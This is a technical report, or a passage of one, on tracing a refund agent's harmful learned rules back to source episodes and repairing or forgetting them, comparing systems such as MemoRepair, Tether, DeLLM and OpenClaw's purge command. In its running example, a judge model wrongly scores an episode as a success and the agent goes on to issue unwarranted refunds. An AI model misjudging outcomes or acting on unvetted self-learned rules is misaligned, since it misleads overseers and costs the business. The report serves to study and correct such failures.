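This is worth doing because the same wrong answer can have different causes. In one example, a user mentions that their budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, and much later says that a friend's app, CoinWatch, works with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's own app works with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of them answered correctly under P2, so they had stored the necessary information but failed to retrieve it. The other three answered correctly only under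 P3, because they had lost the information when they wrote or rewrote their memories. Mem0, for instance, had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was.

The rate of use errors was 3% or less when the model received only the relevant passages. When the team mixed the same passages into the context each agent had actually seen, the rate after 50 sessions rose to 12% for LightMem and 20% for Mem0. A test that supplies only the relevant passages can therefore underestimate how often a model will misuse a good rule when the prompt also contains other material.

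The diagnosis also affects which repair will work. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger gpt-6-luna raised accuracy on facts after 50 sessions from 8% to 94% when the full history was in the prompt. With a simple retrieval system, accuracy rose only from 58% to 62%, because a better model can't use information that retrieval doesn't give it.

Zhu and colleagues say their results point to a likely stage but don't divide the causes exactly. Their questions are also about facts, such as the name of a bank, and most ask for the fact directly. When they gave the agent a task that depended on the same fact, accuracy fell, and most of the wrong replies still looked complete. An investigator should therefore rerun the refund rather than ask the agent what it knows about returns.

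The same substitutions could work for G3 if the investigator measures harm instead of accuracy. Giving the agent every relevant stored rule might reveal that retrieval had missed a manager's instruction to require returns above $50. If the harm continues, the investigator can replace G3 with the transcript of e6, which includes the message about the closed warehouse. If the agent then asks for the grinder back, the fault lies in how the model wrote the rule. If it still skips the return, better wording probably won't help, and the shop would do better to enforce its returns policy in the refund tool.

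## Finding the episodes behind a rule

An investigator who has traced a harmful refund to a rule can use the episodes behind the rule to find out whether the agent learned from a bad decision or a model summarized a sound one badly. How hard those episodes are to find depends on what the software recorded.

### Narrowing a long origin set

Suppose the refund agent has worked for a year, and repeated merges have made G3 part of a longer rule about returns. One clause of the longer rule lets customers keep cheap items, and the rule's origin set contains 100 episodes. Reading all 100 transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours.

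Dates can shorten the list of candidate episodes. If the shop saves its rule store every night and the clause first appears in the version of 12 March, no later episode can be its original source. If that night's consolidation processed eight new episodes, the investigator should start with those. The model also had access to the lessons already in the store, so the clause may have come from one of them. In that case, the investigator looks for the night when that lesson first appeared.

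Comparing successive versions of a rule can also show that no episode is at fault. If the March version let customers keep cheap items "while the warehouse is closed" and the April version left out those words, the April rewrite caused the problem.

Some systems already keep the necessary history. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that works out the rules of games and keeps its rulebook in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. The agent can recover any earlier version or compare two versions, and the software retains the full record of play. Letta's *Context Repositories* also uses Git to store a coding agent's memory, with a message attached to every change.

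Google's hosted memory service keeps a partial record of merges. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, each saved revision contains the new text of the memory and, if a model generated the change, the information the model extracted before merging. An investigator can therefore tell whether a clause was in the extracted text or appeared during the merge. The fields in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* don't include the source session, but developers could add its identifier as a label. Revisions also expire, so this history may be gone while the rule is still in use.

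The history of a single entry can be misleading about where a clause came from if the clause was moved there from another entry. Snapshots of the whole memory, like those in *ChronoMem* (2026), avoid this problem.

Sometimes the investigator knows that the agent's behaviour changed but not which words in its rules caused the change. Git's bisect command handles the equivalent problem in software. The user names a version that works and one that doesn't, tests a version halfway between them, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. For 365 nightly versions of a rule store, this takes about nine tests.

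Knowing when faults usually arise can save more tests. *BISCEPTER* (2026) traces a bug in the compiler GCC to one of 172,573 changes. Ordinary halving needed 18 tests, while a search weighted towards recent changes needed 10. This example is favourable to the method because the faulty change was only 181 changes old. The shop could similarly weight its search towards the weeks before the first complaint, but a rule about a rare situation may stay in the store for months before it does any harm.

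### Searching by wording

If the software kept no link between rules and episodes, the simplest approach is to search the transcripts for text that resembles the rule. Suppose the agent wrote in e6, "We're closed for stocktaking, so please keep the kettle. I've sent your $20 back." Rule G3 is to refund cheap items without asking for them back. The message and the rule share only common words such as "for" and "back", so a keyword search would probably miss e6.

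Software can also use embeddings to compare meanings. But a chat in which the agent refuses a customer's request to keep a cheap broken item may be closer in meaning to G3 than e6 is, because it discusses the same subject more directly.

*MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around facts that no single record states. One question is about an employee's trips abroad. The answer follows from hotel bookings and records of which country each city is in. The only records that contain the word "abroad" are irrelevant, such as a chat remark that Vera is abroad more than at her desk.

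*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) tested software that deletes a fact from a chat history by removing every message whose similarity to the fact exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the model still correctly answered 9% of questions about the deleted facts, and its accuracy on facts it should have kept fell from 100% to 86%. The software deleted facts as thoroughly as a system with recorded links only when the threshold was lowered to 0.1, and accuracy on the other facts then fell to 25.8%. A search for sources at that threshold would also return most of the unrelated messages.

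The right threshold also varied between datasets. At 0.4, the model still answered about half the questions about deleted facts in one dataset and 18% in another. An investigator can use similarity to choose which episodes to test first, but has no reliable way to know when to stop testing.

### Leave-one-out consolidation

A more direct test is to repeat the merge without each episode in turn:

1. Run the consolidation several times on all the episodes, and count how often the rule appears.
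2. Remove one episode and run it the same number of times.
3. Put that episode back, remove the next one, and continue through the list.

If removing an episode makes the rule disappear or become much rarer, the rule depended on that episode. Someone has to judge whether the rule appears, because the model will word it differently each time. For example, "Let customers keep low-value goods" should count as G3.

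Leaving out each of 100 episodes in turn, with five repeats, takes 500 runs, plus five with every episode included. Five repeats may be too few. If the rule appears in only 60% of runs with all the episodes, the chance that it is missing from all five runs by luck is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Across 100 episodes, about one would be wrongly identified as a source of the rule, so the investigator should retest any episode the method identifies.

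A cheaper version measures how likely the model is to write the rule's exact text. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines this score for any source in a prompt, which for an episode *eᵢ* would be

log *P*(rule | all episodes) − log *P*(rule | all episodes except *eᵢ*)

With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means that removing the episode made the text about ten times less likely. The calculation needs one pass through the model per episode, plus one pass with all the episodes, so 100 episodes need 101 passes. It works only if the developer can see the model's probabilities, which many hosted services don't fully reveal. The score also applies to only one wording of the rule.

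*ContextCite* (2024) reduces the number of passes further by removing about half of the sources at random in each pass and estimating each source's contribution from the results. With 32 such passes, it identified the sources behind a model's statement at least as well as removing sources one at a time did. Those tests used tasks such as summarizing a news article, and merging 100 episodes may be harder.

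The rule may also not come from any episode. Many shops let customers keep cheap items, so a model could have learned the idea in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends the AttriBoT score to cover this possibility. It adds up the positive scores of all *k* sources and credits a source only if its share of the total is at least 1/*k*. Anything below that counts as the model's own knowledge. Because the shares add up to one, at least one source always qualifies unless no score is positive. A tiny chance effect could therefore be enough to attribute the rule to an episode. A safer check is to run the consolidation without any episode about returns. If G3 still appears, the model doesn't need the shop's records to write it.

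### Search by halving

If exactly one episode is responsible, repeatedly halving the list is much faster. The investigator first runs the consolidation on 50 of the 100 episodes and keeps whichever half contains the source. Seven such steps leave a single episode. With five runs per step, the search takes 35 runs.

The method comes from software debugging. In *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, Zeller (1999) used an automated version to find, within a few hours, the one change among 178,000 changed lines that had broken a program.

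Halving is less reliable when results vary between runs, because one wrong result discards the half that contains the source. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Repeating each run five times and taking the majority result raises that chance to about 94%. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Johnston and Nickell, 2021) describes the same problem in software tests and proposes updating a probability model after each test instead of repeating every test. In a study of more than 13,000 broken tests at Google, this approach was more accurate than ordinary halving.

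Repeats don't help if several episodes would each have produced the rule. Suppose episodes 17 and 68 both describe a refund without a return, and either is enough. The first 50 episodes produce the rule, so the investigator discards the other 50 and eventually finds episode 17. The results don't show that episode 68 also supports the rule. If the shop deletes only episode 17 and consolidates again, the rule comes back because episode 68 is still there.

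Zeller's remedy is to remove the cause the search found and search again. Finding each additional episode takes about 35 more runs. If any one of 40 episodes would be enough to produce the rule, finding them all takes about 1,400 runs, far more than testing every episode separately.

Removing episodes one at a time would find none of the 40, because the other 39 would still produce the rule. In the original store of six episodes, leave-one-out consolidation would show that G3 depends on e6 but find no source for G1, since any of e1, e2 and e3 would produce it. Leave-one-out can identify only the episodes that appear in every sufficient combination of sources, so it works best on rules with a single source and worst on rules that many episodes support. Removing random halves, as ContextCite does, works better because about a quarter of the runs would lack both episode 17 and episode 68.

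Halving also needs a change if the rule depends on two episodes that fall in different halves, as can happen with harmful rules that act together. Zeller's algorithm then searches each half while keeping all of the other half in place. In the worst case, where every episode is necessary, it needs nearly two tests per episode, so running each test five times for 100 episodes could take almost 1,000 runs.

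All of this assumes that if a group of episodes produces the rule, any larger group containing it will too. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses Zeller's technique to shorten the descriptions of agents' skills, states the same assumption. Consolidation can easily violate this assumption. A model that reads only e6 may write that customers can keep cheap items, but if it also reads 50 episodes in which the agent asked for the item back, it may write the opposite.

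### When a rerun is a different experiment

The rerun also has to follow the original schedule, because Zhang and colleagues found that models write different lessons from the same episodes depending on whether they read them in one pass or in a stream. Suppose the shop consolidated its 100 episodes over ten nights, ten at a time. To test an episode from the first night, the investigator has to repeat all ten nights, while an episode from the last night requires repeating only one. Testing every episode five times therefore takes 2,750 consolidation calls instead of 500, even if the shop saved the rule store each night and can restart from any point.

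A changed model or prompt is a more serious problem. If the shop has since told the model to preserve conditions, the model may now write that customers can keep cheap items when the warehouse is closed. It then won't produce G3 even with e6 included, although e6 may well have led to G3 under the old prompt. Conversely, a new model may write G3 without e6. These results show which rules the current process would draw from the episodes, which helps prevent new errors but gives little evidence of how the old rule arose.

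Recording the model's name may not be enough to restore the original conditions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* that a hosted model can change behind a fixed name, even at a temperature of zero. They published the stored output of every model call in their experiments so that others could reproduce the figures. A company could store its consolidation calls too, but it couldn't use them for leave-one-out tests, because no stored call shows what the model would have written without e6. Those tests require a copy of the original model, which the company can keep only if the weights are available.

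### Dependencies that models infer or people supply

Some systems follow dependencies between memories without rerunning anything. Wang and colleagues' Tether has a model write down what each conclusion depends on. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team, starts from dependencies that annotators supplied. Ohrimenko's DeLLM records which messages went into each prompt.

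| System | What the system receives | What a model infers | Accuracy of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | Sentences in the chat that state each dependency | Which stored conclusions rest on which items | 99.8% of links found if stated with the conclusion, 84% if stated earlier, 66% if stated later |
| PACMI | Links between existing memories | Which memory a new piece of evidence replaces | Correct in all 100 test cases |
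| DeLLM | A log of the messages in each prompt | Nothing | Not applicable |

Tether stops presenting a conclusion as settled when anything beneath it fails. Wang and colleagues tested it with a simulated agent that publishes items such as software libraries after checking that they pass verification. A library may depend on a machine-learning model, which in turn depends on a signing key. If someone later revokes the key, the agent's record that the library passed is out of date, but the revocation notice doesn't mention the library. An agent with a memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had failed for such indirect reasons, compared with 0.3% for an agent with Tether.

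That result depends on nearly complete links. The model recovered 2,574 of 2,578 links when the user stated the dependency in the same session as the request for verification. When the user had stated it in an earlier session, the model recorded all 274 links whose statements the software retrieved, and none of the other 52. When the statement came afterwards, the model often saved it as a separate fact instead of linking it to the earlier conclusion. In these split conversations, the agent published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

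Longer chains are also more likely to break. If each link has a probability *p* of being missing, the chance that a chain of *d* links is broken is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*. For a skill three steps away from its episode, with 10% of links missing, that is 27%. False links did less harm in these tests, because they only made the agent repeat some checks. They would do more harm in an investigation, where they could lead the investigator to blame the wrong episode.

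The bigger obstacle for learned rules is that Tether's model only had to copy relationships stated in the chat, such as which key signed a service. Wang and colleagues didn't test dependencies that a model would have to infer. No sentence in e6 states that G3 depends on it, so 99.8% is not a fair estimate of how well a model would link rules to episodes. The tests also didn't include an attacker, and inferred links held up poorly when Louck tested them against one.

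**PACMI.** Each test case has six memories, three of which form a chain. For example, a memory that a hotel has rooms supports a recommendation, which a booking plan then uses. When new evidence shows that the hotel is sold out, a model identifies the outdated memory, and code follows the supplied links to the recommendation and the plan. PACMI marked every affected memory correctly, but Wang and colleagues note that this is because it was given the links, and they call inferring such links from raw text an unsolved problem.

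PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Most of that gain seems to come from a separate step that checks whether a question is based on an outdated assumption. Without that step, errors on questions with a false assumption rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. When PACMI didn't follow the links, total errors rose only from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be chance. The prompt had room for five of the six memories, so it usually included the new evidence even without the links.

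Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, works on individual messages in a conversation. If a user says "I live in Paris" and later asks for help with something else, the reply may reveal the city without naming it. DeLLM retrieves up to five relevant messages for each new prompt and records a link from each to the reply. To delete a message, it follows these links and removes every reply that the message could have influenced, directly or through other replies.

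In a test with invented personal facts, models correctly answered 2.5% of questions about deleted facts, close to the 1–2% they got right with no memory, and they still answered all the questions about other facts. The links are complete for replies that pass through the system, but they include messages that the model received but did not use. They also miss connections between a user's own messages, such as the connection to a later remark about running beside the Seine. Older conversations have no recorded links, so Ohrimenko had to use similarity instead for a set of existing transcripts.

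DeLLM's precision depends on short prompts. Ohrimenko notes that if every prompt included the previous exchange, deleting one message would require deleting everything after it. Consolidation, as in Anthropic's Dreams, has the same problem because a log of the prompt links every new rule to every episode the model read. Still, with that log, an investigator who tests episodes by leaving them out only has to test the ones the model read.

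### When the episodes are gone

With an origin set, the shop can identify e6 as the source of G3 even if it has deleted its transcripts. Without one, it can at best list plausible sources.

Other records can shorten that list. Suppose a backup shows that G3 first appeared on 12 March, and payment records show nine refunds since the previous consolidation, only one without a return. The warehouse's calendar shows that the warehouse was closed that day. The kettle refund is then a likely source, but not a certain one, because a customer may have suggested the idea in a chat that ended without a refund, or the model may have supplied it from its training.

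The investigator could write a substitute transcript from these records and give it to the original model, if that model is still available. Suppose the model produces G3 in 12 of 20 runs with the substitute and in 3 of 20 with only unrelated episodes. It is then about four times as likely to produce the rule after reading something like e6. But any similar episode would give the same result, and the investigator wrote the substitute with G3 in mind, which may have made it more suggestive of the rule than the real conversation.

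Ruling episodes out is easier. An episode that began after the rule first appeared can't have been its original source, whatever the missing transcript contained. If a customer's conversation came before the rule, the shop can say that it is an unlikely source, but can't promise that it had no influence on the rule.

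## Withdrawing a bad lesson and what was built on it

Finding the episode behind a bad rule doesn't repair the rule store. By then, a model may have merged the lesson from that episode into a rule and built a skill on that rule, and the software may have copied both into a search index and a backup.

### What one bad episode affects

Suppose the shop's refunds team reviews e3, the episode in which the refund agent asked for a photo of a broken lamp and then paid the customer. The photo shows a different lamp. The language model that judged the transcript had counted the episode as a success, because a photo arrived and the customer got a refund. The mistake reaches one lesson, one rule and one skill:

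| Item | Connection to e3 | Other source episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson from e3 | Its only source | None |
| G1: ask for a photo before refunding a damaged item | One of three sources | e1, e2 |
| S: for a cheap damaged item, ask for a photo, then refund without a return | Through G1 | e1, e2, e6 |
| G2: offer store credit if a refund fails | None | e4, e5 |
| G3: refund cheap items without a return | None | e6 |

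Deleting one entry doesn't remove the advice from the others. If the shop deletes the transcript of e3, the lesson stays in the store. If it deletes the lesson, G1 still contains the advice, because a model has already merged it in. If it deletes or rewords G1, S still has a copy of the old instruction. And if the shop deletes the lesson, G1 and S but keeps the transcript with its wrong verdict, the next consolidation may write the lesson again.

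### Remove, subtract or rebuild

The simplest repair is to delete every affected item in full. Code can do this without a model, and no rule made from e3 survives. But this leaves the agent with G2 and G3, so it would refund a cheap damaged item without requiring a photo or a return, even though e1 and e2 were sound reasons to ask for a photo.

The shop could instead ask a model to subtract e3 from G1, but that requires information about what e3 contributed. All three lessons gave the same advice, so the model would probably return the same sentence, which happens to be correct in this case. If G1 also included a clause allowing customers to send the photo as a link, the model might delete it because e3 mentions a link, even though e2 does too. Nobody could tell from the new text whether the model had removed too much or too little.

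Rebuilding avoids this guesswork by starting from the sources that remain. A model writes G1 again from e1 and e2, then builds S from the new G1 and from G3, which comes from e6. This keeps what the other episodes support, but it works only if those episodes or their lessons still exist. The new wording may also differ from the old for reasons unrelated to e3.

The shop may want to keep e3 and correct its verdict to a failure. A model could then draw a more useful lesson from it, such as checking that the photo shows the item the customer ordered. That would improve G1, whereas deleting e3 would only return G1 to the lessons from e1 and e2.

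### Truth maintenance

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979, Jon Doyle published a truth maintenance system, which runs alongside a program that draws inferences. For each inference, the system records a justification listing the statements that the conclusion directly depends on. A statement is "in" (currently believed) if it has at least one justification whose premises are all in. When it loses its last such justification, it goes "out".

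For the refund agent, G1 would have three justifications, one from each of e1, e2 and e3. G3 would have one, from e6, and the skill S would have one that requires both G1 and G3. Withdrawing e3 would leave S in use, but withdrawing e6 would take both G3 and S out of use, which matches the polynomial for S. If the refunds team later reinstates e6, the system can restore G3 and S from the recorded justifications without any new inference. That is a reason to mark a withdrawn item as out of use instead of deleting it, unless the purpose is to erase someone's data.

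A rule's support must not depend on the rule itself. The earlier rule that told the agent to replace late parcels at once had eight supporting episodes, but six of them came from following the rule. If the shop withdraws the two original episodes, the other six shouldn't keep the rule in force, because they depend on it. Doyle's system accepts only chains of support that don't loop back.

A justification can also depend on the absence of evidence, as in "believe A unless there is evidence to the contrary". A new fact can then invalidate an old conclusion. The shop could store G1 as a rule that holds unless the refunds team has objected to it.

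De Kleer's system in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) labels every statement with the sets of basic assumptions under which it holds. The label of S would be {e1, e6}, {e2, e6} and {e3, e6}, the same sufficient combinations of sources that a developer could store in place of a provenance polynomial. To withdraw e3, the software deletes every set that contains it and keeps any statement that still has a set left, without having to trace the chain from e3 through G1 to S.

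De Kleer wanted this partly for finding faults in electronic circuits, where a program has to consider several incompatible ideas about which component has failed. Similarly, the shop could compare its rule store with e3 removed, with e6 removed and with both removed before deciding what to withdraw. But the labels can become very long. If a skill needs three rules and each rule has ten alternative sources, the skill's label has 1,000 sets.

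Truth maintenance systems treat a conclusion as the same no matter how many justifications it has. But when a model writes a rule, the wording may include a detail from e3 even if either e1 or e2 alone would have been enough to produce the general advice. Truth maintenance can therefore show that G1 still has support, but not that its text is free of e3. That may be enough when the shop is withdrawing a mistaken verdict, but if a customer wants their data erased, the shop also has to remove or rebuild the text.

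### How MemoRepair rebuilds affected items

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, combine withdrawal with rebuilding. (This is a third group with a lead author named Zhao.) Their method handles three kinds of event: someone deletes a source, someone corrects it, or a tool changes so that stored procedures no longer work. If the shop deleted e3, the repair would go as follows:

1. **Withdraw.** The software follows the recorded links from e3 and takes everything it reaches out of service. That includes G1 and S, but not G2 or G3. It ignores links that only mark two items as similar.
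2. **Rebuild.** Code chooses a method for each withdrawn item. It recalculates a cached result, asks a model to rewrite a summary or skill from the surviving sources, or gives the item up if too little survives. It rebuilds G1 before S, because S needs the new G1.
3. **Validate.** The software tests each new version, for example by checking its format, trying it on earlier tasks or running its code in a sandbox.
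4. **Republish.** An item returns to service only if it passes and everything it needs has passed too. If the new G1 fails, S stays out.

Withdrawal comes first so that the agent can't act on the old rules during the repair. Without that step, repairs took about half the time, but every affected item stayed available until the repairs finished.

Rebuilding everything may cost more than it is worth, so the software chooses which items to attempt. It looks for the selection with the highest total of

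*w* − λ*c*

where *w* is an item's value, *c* is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how much cost matters. It can't select an item without also selecting the affected items that it needs. With λ = 0.3, suppose G1 has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, while S has a value of 3 and a cost of 2. G1 scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it isn't worth rebuilding for its own sake. S scores 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. Rebuilding both scores 2.2, so the software rebuilds both. Zhao and colleagues show that a standard calculation on graphs, the minimum cut, always finds the best selection.

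### What MemoRepair recovered

Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, on records from two benchmarks, ToolBench and MemoryArena. After a source became invalid, these systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in service. Between 92.4% and 99.7% of the agents' later actions still used invalid information.

MemoRepair left 0% in service, but that follows from its design. If the links are complete, withdrawal reaches every affected item, and simply deleting all of them scores 0% too. The more informative figure is how much came back. Of the affected items that the software had not already given up on, these shares returned to service:

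| Event | ToolBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| Source deleted | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Source corrected | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| Tool changed | 36.5% | 17.0% |

More than half of the items stayed out of service in every case. Attempting every possible repair would have recovered only slightly more, and MemoRepair did 57% to 76% as much repair work. Deletion was the hardest case because many items in MemoryArena needed the deleted source as an input. Corrections did better because they supply a replacement, which is another reason to correct the verdict on e3 instead of deleting the episode.

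The experiment doesn't show how much the rebuilt items help an agent, because Zhao and colleagues calculate their "task score" by subtracting points for missing and outdated items, not by counting the tasks the agent completed.

Their test of validation is more useful to a developer. Checking only a rebuilt item's format gave a false-pass rate of 88.6%. Testing only on earlier tasks reduced the rate to 29.8%, and the full set of checks reduced it to zero. Zhao and colleagues add that an item can pass every check they implemented and still be wrong in some later situation.

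### The effect of missing links

The 0% also depends on having every link. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed a small share of the links at random before the repair.

| Links missing | Affected items left in service |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

Here, a provenance record that was 99% complete left more than one in six of the affected items in use, because one missing link hides everything beyond it. If the software had lost the link from the e3 lesson to G1, it would also have missed S, even with a perfect record of how a model built S from G1.

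The figures are close to those given by the formula for a broken chain, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*, for a chain of about 19 links. With 1% of links missing, the formula gives 17.4%. The paper doesn't report the real chain lengths, so the formula is only a rough guide to why the figures rise so fast. The same share of missing links would do less harm in a store with short chains. The refund agent's rules are only two or three steps from their episodes, but a store that rewrites its rules every night could build up long chains within weeks.

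### Whether the rebuilt item is right

Withdrawing the right items is only part of a repair. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the other part separately in *MemShift*. Their synthetic assistants keep values worked out from a person's records. One example is a list of important contacts, defined as people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The experimenters then changed a record, deleted one, or changed the definition.

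After a change of definition, one memory never noticed that its stored values were out of date, and 7.5% of the affected values it supplied were right. Another noticed nearly every change and asked its model to work out each value again, and 6.7% were right. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the two memories had the same fault. Xu and colleagues separate the faults with

accuracy after a change = (1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*

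where *m* is the share of changes the memory missed, *r* is how often its repairs were right, and *a* is how often the values it didn't repair were right anyway. The second memory had almost no missed changes, but *r* was only 6.7%.

Each of the four open-weight models correctly recalculated at most 25% of the changed values that depended on a definition, compared with at least 91% for ordinary code. Programs that the models wrote to do the calculation closed most of the gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% right without a program, but only when it could read every relevant record, which took up to 44,357 tokens for a single value. With the usual selection of records, it got 50.0%.

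A model would probably do better with G1, which needs no counting. In the same tests, Qwen3.5-9B got simple facts, such as someone's employer, right about 68% to 89% of the time. But if the shop had a rule that "cheap" means below the average price of last month's returns, code should recalculate that average after each withdrawal.

Xu and colleagues also found that, after a change of definition, tracking only the sources a model cites missed 32.4% of the changed values, mostly because new records had become relevant after the model wrote those values. An origin set has the same limit. A change to e6 would prompt a review of G3, but a new episode that contradicted G3 would not, because it isn't in G3's origin set. The shop still needs the search for contradictions described earlier.

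### Dependency-guided rollback

A bad memory can also affect work in progress. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from a failed task and a memory already identified as faulty, and repair both the answer and the memory store. Their graph therefore includes the agent's claims, plans, tool calls and answers as well as its memories.

In one case, an agent's summary correctly said that a customer had 30 days to return an order. An update changed this to 45 days, and the agent repeated the wrong figure. Tracing forward from the update, the software found five memories and 16 steps that might be affected. It kept four memories because they had other support. It deleted the faulty summary and reran the update, which now produced 30 days. It then wrote a new final answer.

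The test had 150 such cases in shopping, travel and customer support, with faults the experimenters had planted. All the methods below used GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues counted a case as recovered if the new answer was right. They then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent, asked the last question again, and counted how many of the recovered cases went wrong.

| Method | Recovered | Went wrong again | Model calls per case | Recovered and stayed right |
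|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 | About 63% |
| A language model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 | About 68% |
| Rollback that reruns every step it can | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 | About 78% |
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 | About 33% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, multiplies the share of cases recovered by the share of those that stayed right. By this measure, the repair planned by a language model beats dependency-guided rollback, which initially gave more correct answers but didn't last as well. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, however, the two methods were about equal (67% for rollback and 66% for the language model's plan), and with Qwen3.6-27B rollback was ahead (62% to 49%). Each figure comes from a single run.

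Most of the relapses came from one type of fault, in which an old memory had survived a failed update. Rollback recovered 94.1% of these cases, but 78.1% of them went wrong again. This is probably because the software reruns only the steps that affect the current answer, so it deleted the old value without always storing the new one. Rerunning nearly everything fixed far more of the store at about four times the cost, which is probably worth it for a rule that the agent will follow hundreds of times.

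### The check for independent support

Before invalidating an affected item, the software checks whether the item has other support. A claim, plan or answer passes if at least one of its direct sources lies outside the affected part of the graph. The user's message doesn't count, because it prompted the step but doesn't confirm it. A memory built from other memories passes if the software can trace it back to any unaffected source. Items that pass can't then support each other, which prevents the circular support that Doyle's system also rules out.

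An item passes if one unaffected source supports it, even if that source supports only part of it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets both a destination and a budget. The plan passes if an unaffected source supports the destination, although the budget may have come from the faulty memory.

The check was so lenient that the software kept 141 of the 143 derived memories that a fault might have affected, and it didn't quarantine the other two. Memory repair in this test therefore mainly involved deleting the memories that someone had already identified as faulty and rerunning the steps that had produced them. When Wang and colleagues turned the check off, recovery rose from 85.3% to 88.0%, and the share of sound memories that survived fell from 100% to 98.6%.

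This check would handle e3 well, since e1 and e2 still support G1, but it would handle e6 badly. Skill S would pass because it can be traced back to e1 through G1, even though its advice to skip the return came only from e6. G3 has no other source and would fail, but it might stay in use anyway. The software quarantines an unsupported memory only if it repeats a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or identifier, and "Refund cheap items without asking for them back" contains none. The method suits stored facts, like a 45-day refund window, better than general rules.

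### Effects outside the agent

Repairing the rule store does not recover money the agent has already paid. Wang and colleagues limit their method to the agent's own records and memory, and warn against simply rerunning a step that changed something outside them. If the software replayed e3 with the real refund tool, the customer might get a second refund. A replay needs a simulated tool, a tool that recognizes a repeated request, or an action that reverses the original one.

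The method also leaves earlier answers unchanged. The 45-day refund window affected four answers, but the method rewrites only the last. A customer who read one of the other three may still plan to return the order on day 40, and someone has to tell them that the answer was wrong.

If the provenance record includes which rules were in the prompt during each episode, the shop can list every refund the agent made while S or G3 was in force. Staff can then decide which customers to contact and which losses to accept. Without this information, they would have to review every refund since the rule first appeared.

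### OpenClaw's purge command

OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose source table was described earlier, has a command, `openclaw memory forget`, for withdrawing what the agent learned from particular conversations. The user selects sessions by identifier, participant, or source, such as Gmail, and a preview lists what the command would remove.

The command removes a whole entry if any of its sources is selected, so purging e3 would remove G1 too. OpenClaw's plan rules out asking a model to remove one source's contribution from an entry. The report lists entries with mixed sources, and the user can run consolidation again to see what the remaining sessions still support, though this may not produce a replacement. Selecting a participant removes entries drawn from anything in that person's sessions, including what other people said.

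Much of the work lies in finding copies. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the command also clears the following:

- the session text that the software collected for consolidation;
- search-index entries and the agent's whole cache of embeddings, which the software can regenerate;
- short-term memory;
- the backups that consolidation makes before it rewrites a memory file;
- any line in the memory files or the agent's diary that quotes the collected text exactly.

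The plan justifies including the backups with the remark that "a deletion that survives in a backup namespace is not a deletion".

The command leaves the original transcripts in place. OpenClaw keeps a record of the text it has already processed, and the purge clears that record for the selected sessions, so the old transcripts would look new at the next consolidation and the agent would learn the same lessons again. To prevent this, the command stores a lasting marker for each session, showing that it is forgotten, before removing anything. Consolidation, imports of old sessions and search indexing all check for the marker. An indexing job already running during the purge checks again before it publishes its results. OpenClaw's release notes also list fixes for forgotten content that survived a retry or returned after it had been removed.

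A marker applies to one session in one agent's store. Keeping the same customer's next conversation out of memory requires a separate rule. The shop also can't purge e3 and then have the agent learn from it as a failure, because consolidation will skip that session.

The purge can't find exports, outside backups, copies held by other agents, or paraphrases that have no source record. If the agent edited a memory file directly, the report lists the file for a person to review. Skill S would also remain, because the command doesn't cover the separate skill store. According to OpenClaw, the markers stop the software from rereading a session but don't prove that the data is physically gone from the disk.

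### Asking an agent to forget

Most people would ask the agent in chat to forget something rather than look up a session identifier. *Can Agents Forget When Asked* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether this works. It has 50 long synthetic conversations with 135 requests to forget. Some requests cover a single fact, and others cover a whole category, a period of time, or a conclusion the agent could infer from other facts.

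Each conversation has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests to forget. An agent gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembers the fact in that version, because otherwise an agent that never stored the fact would seem to have forgotten it.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, and also models that had the full conversation in their prompt. No combination of system and model passed more than 1.5% of the requests, or two out of 135, and most passed none. The standard is strict. To pass, an agent must withhold the fact from direct and indirect questions, still recall three unrelated facts, and still be able to learn a similar new one. One wrong answer fails the request, so the separate scores are more informative. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

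| System | Forgot when asked directly | Withheld the fact from indirect questions | Kept unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation in the prompt | 53.6% | 32.9% | 46.0% |
| LangMem | 40.6% | 35.7% | 74.0% |
| A-MEM | 29.5% | 21.2% | 54.0% |
| SimpleMem | 17.9% | 20.0% | 84.7% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% | 12.6% | 86.7% |
| LightMem | 12.9% | 10.4% | 94.0% |
| Simple retrieval | 12.5% | 11.8% | 64.7% |

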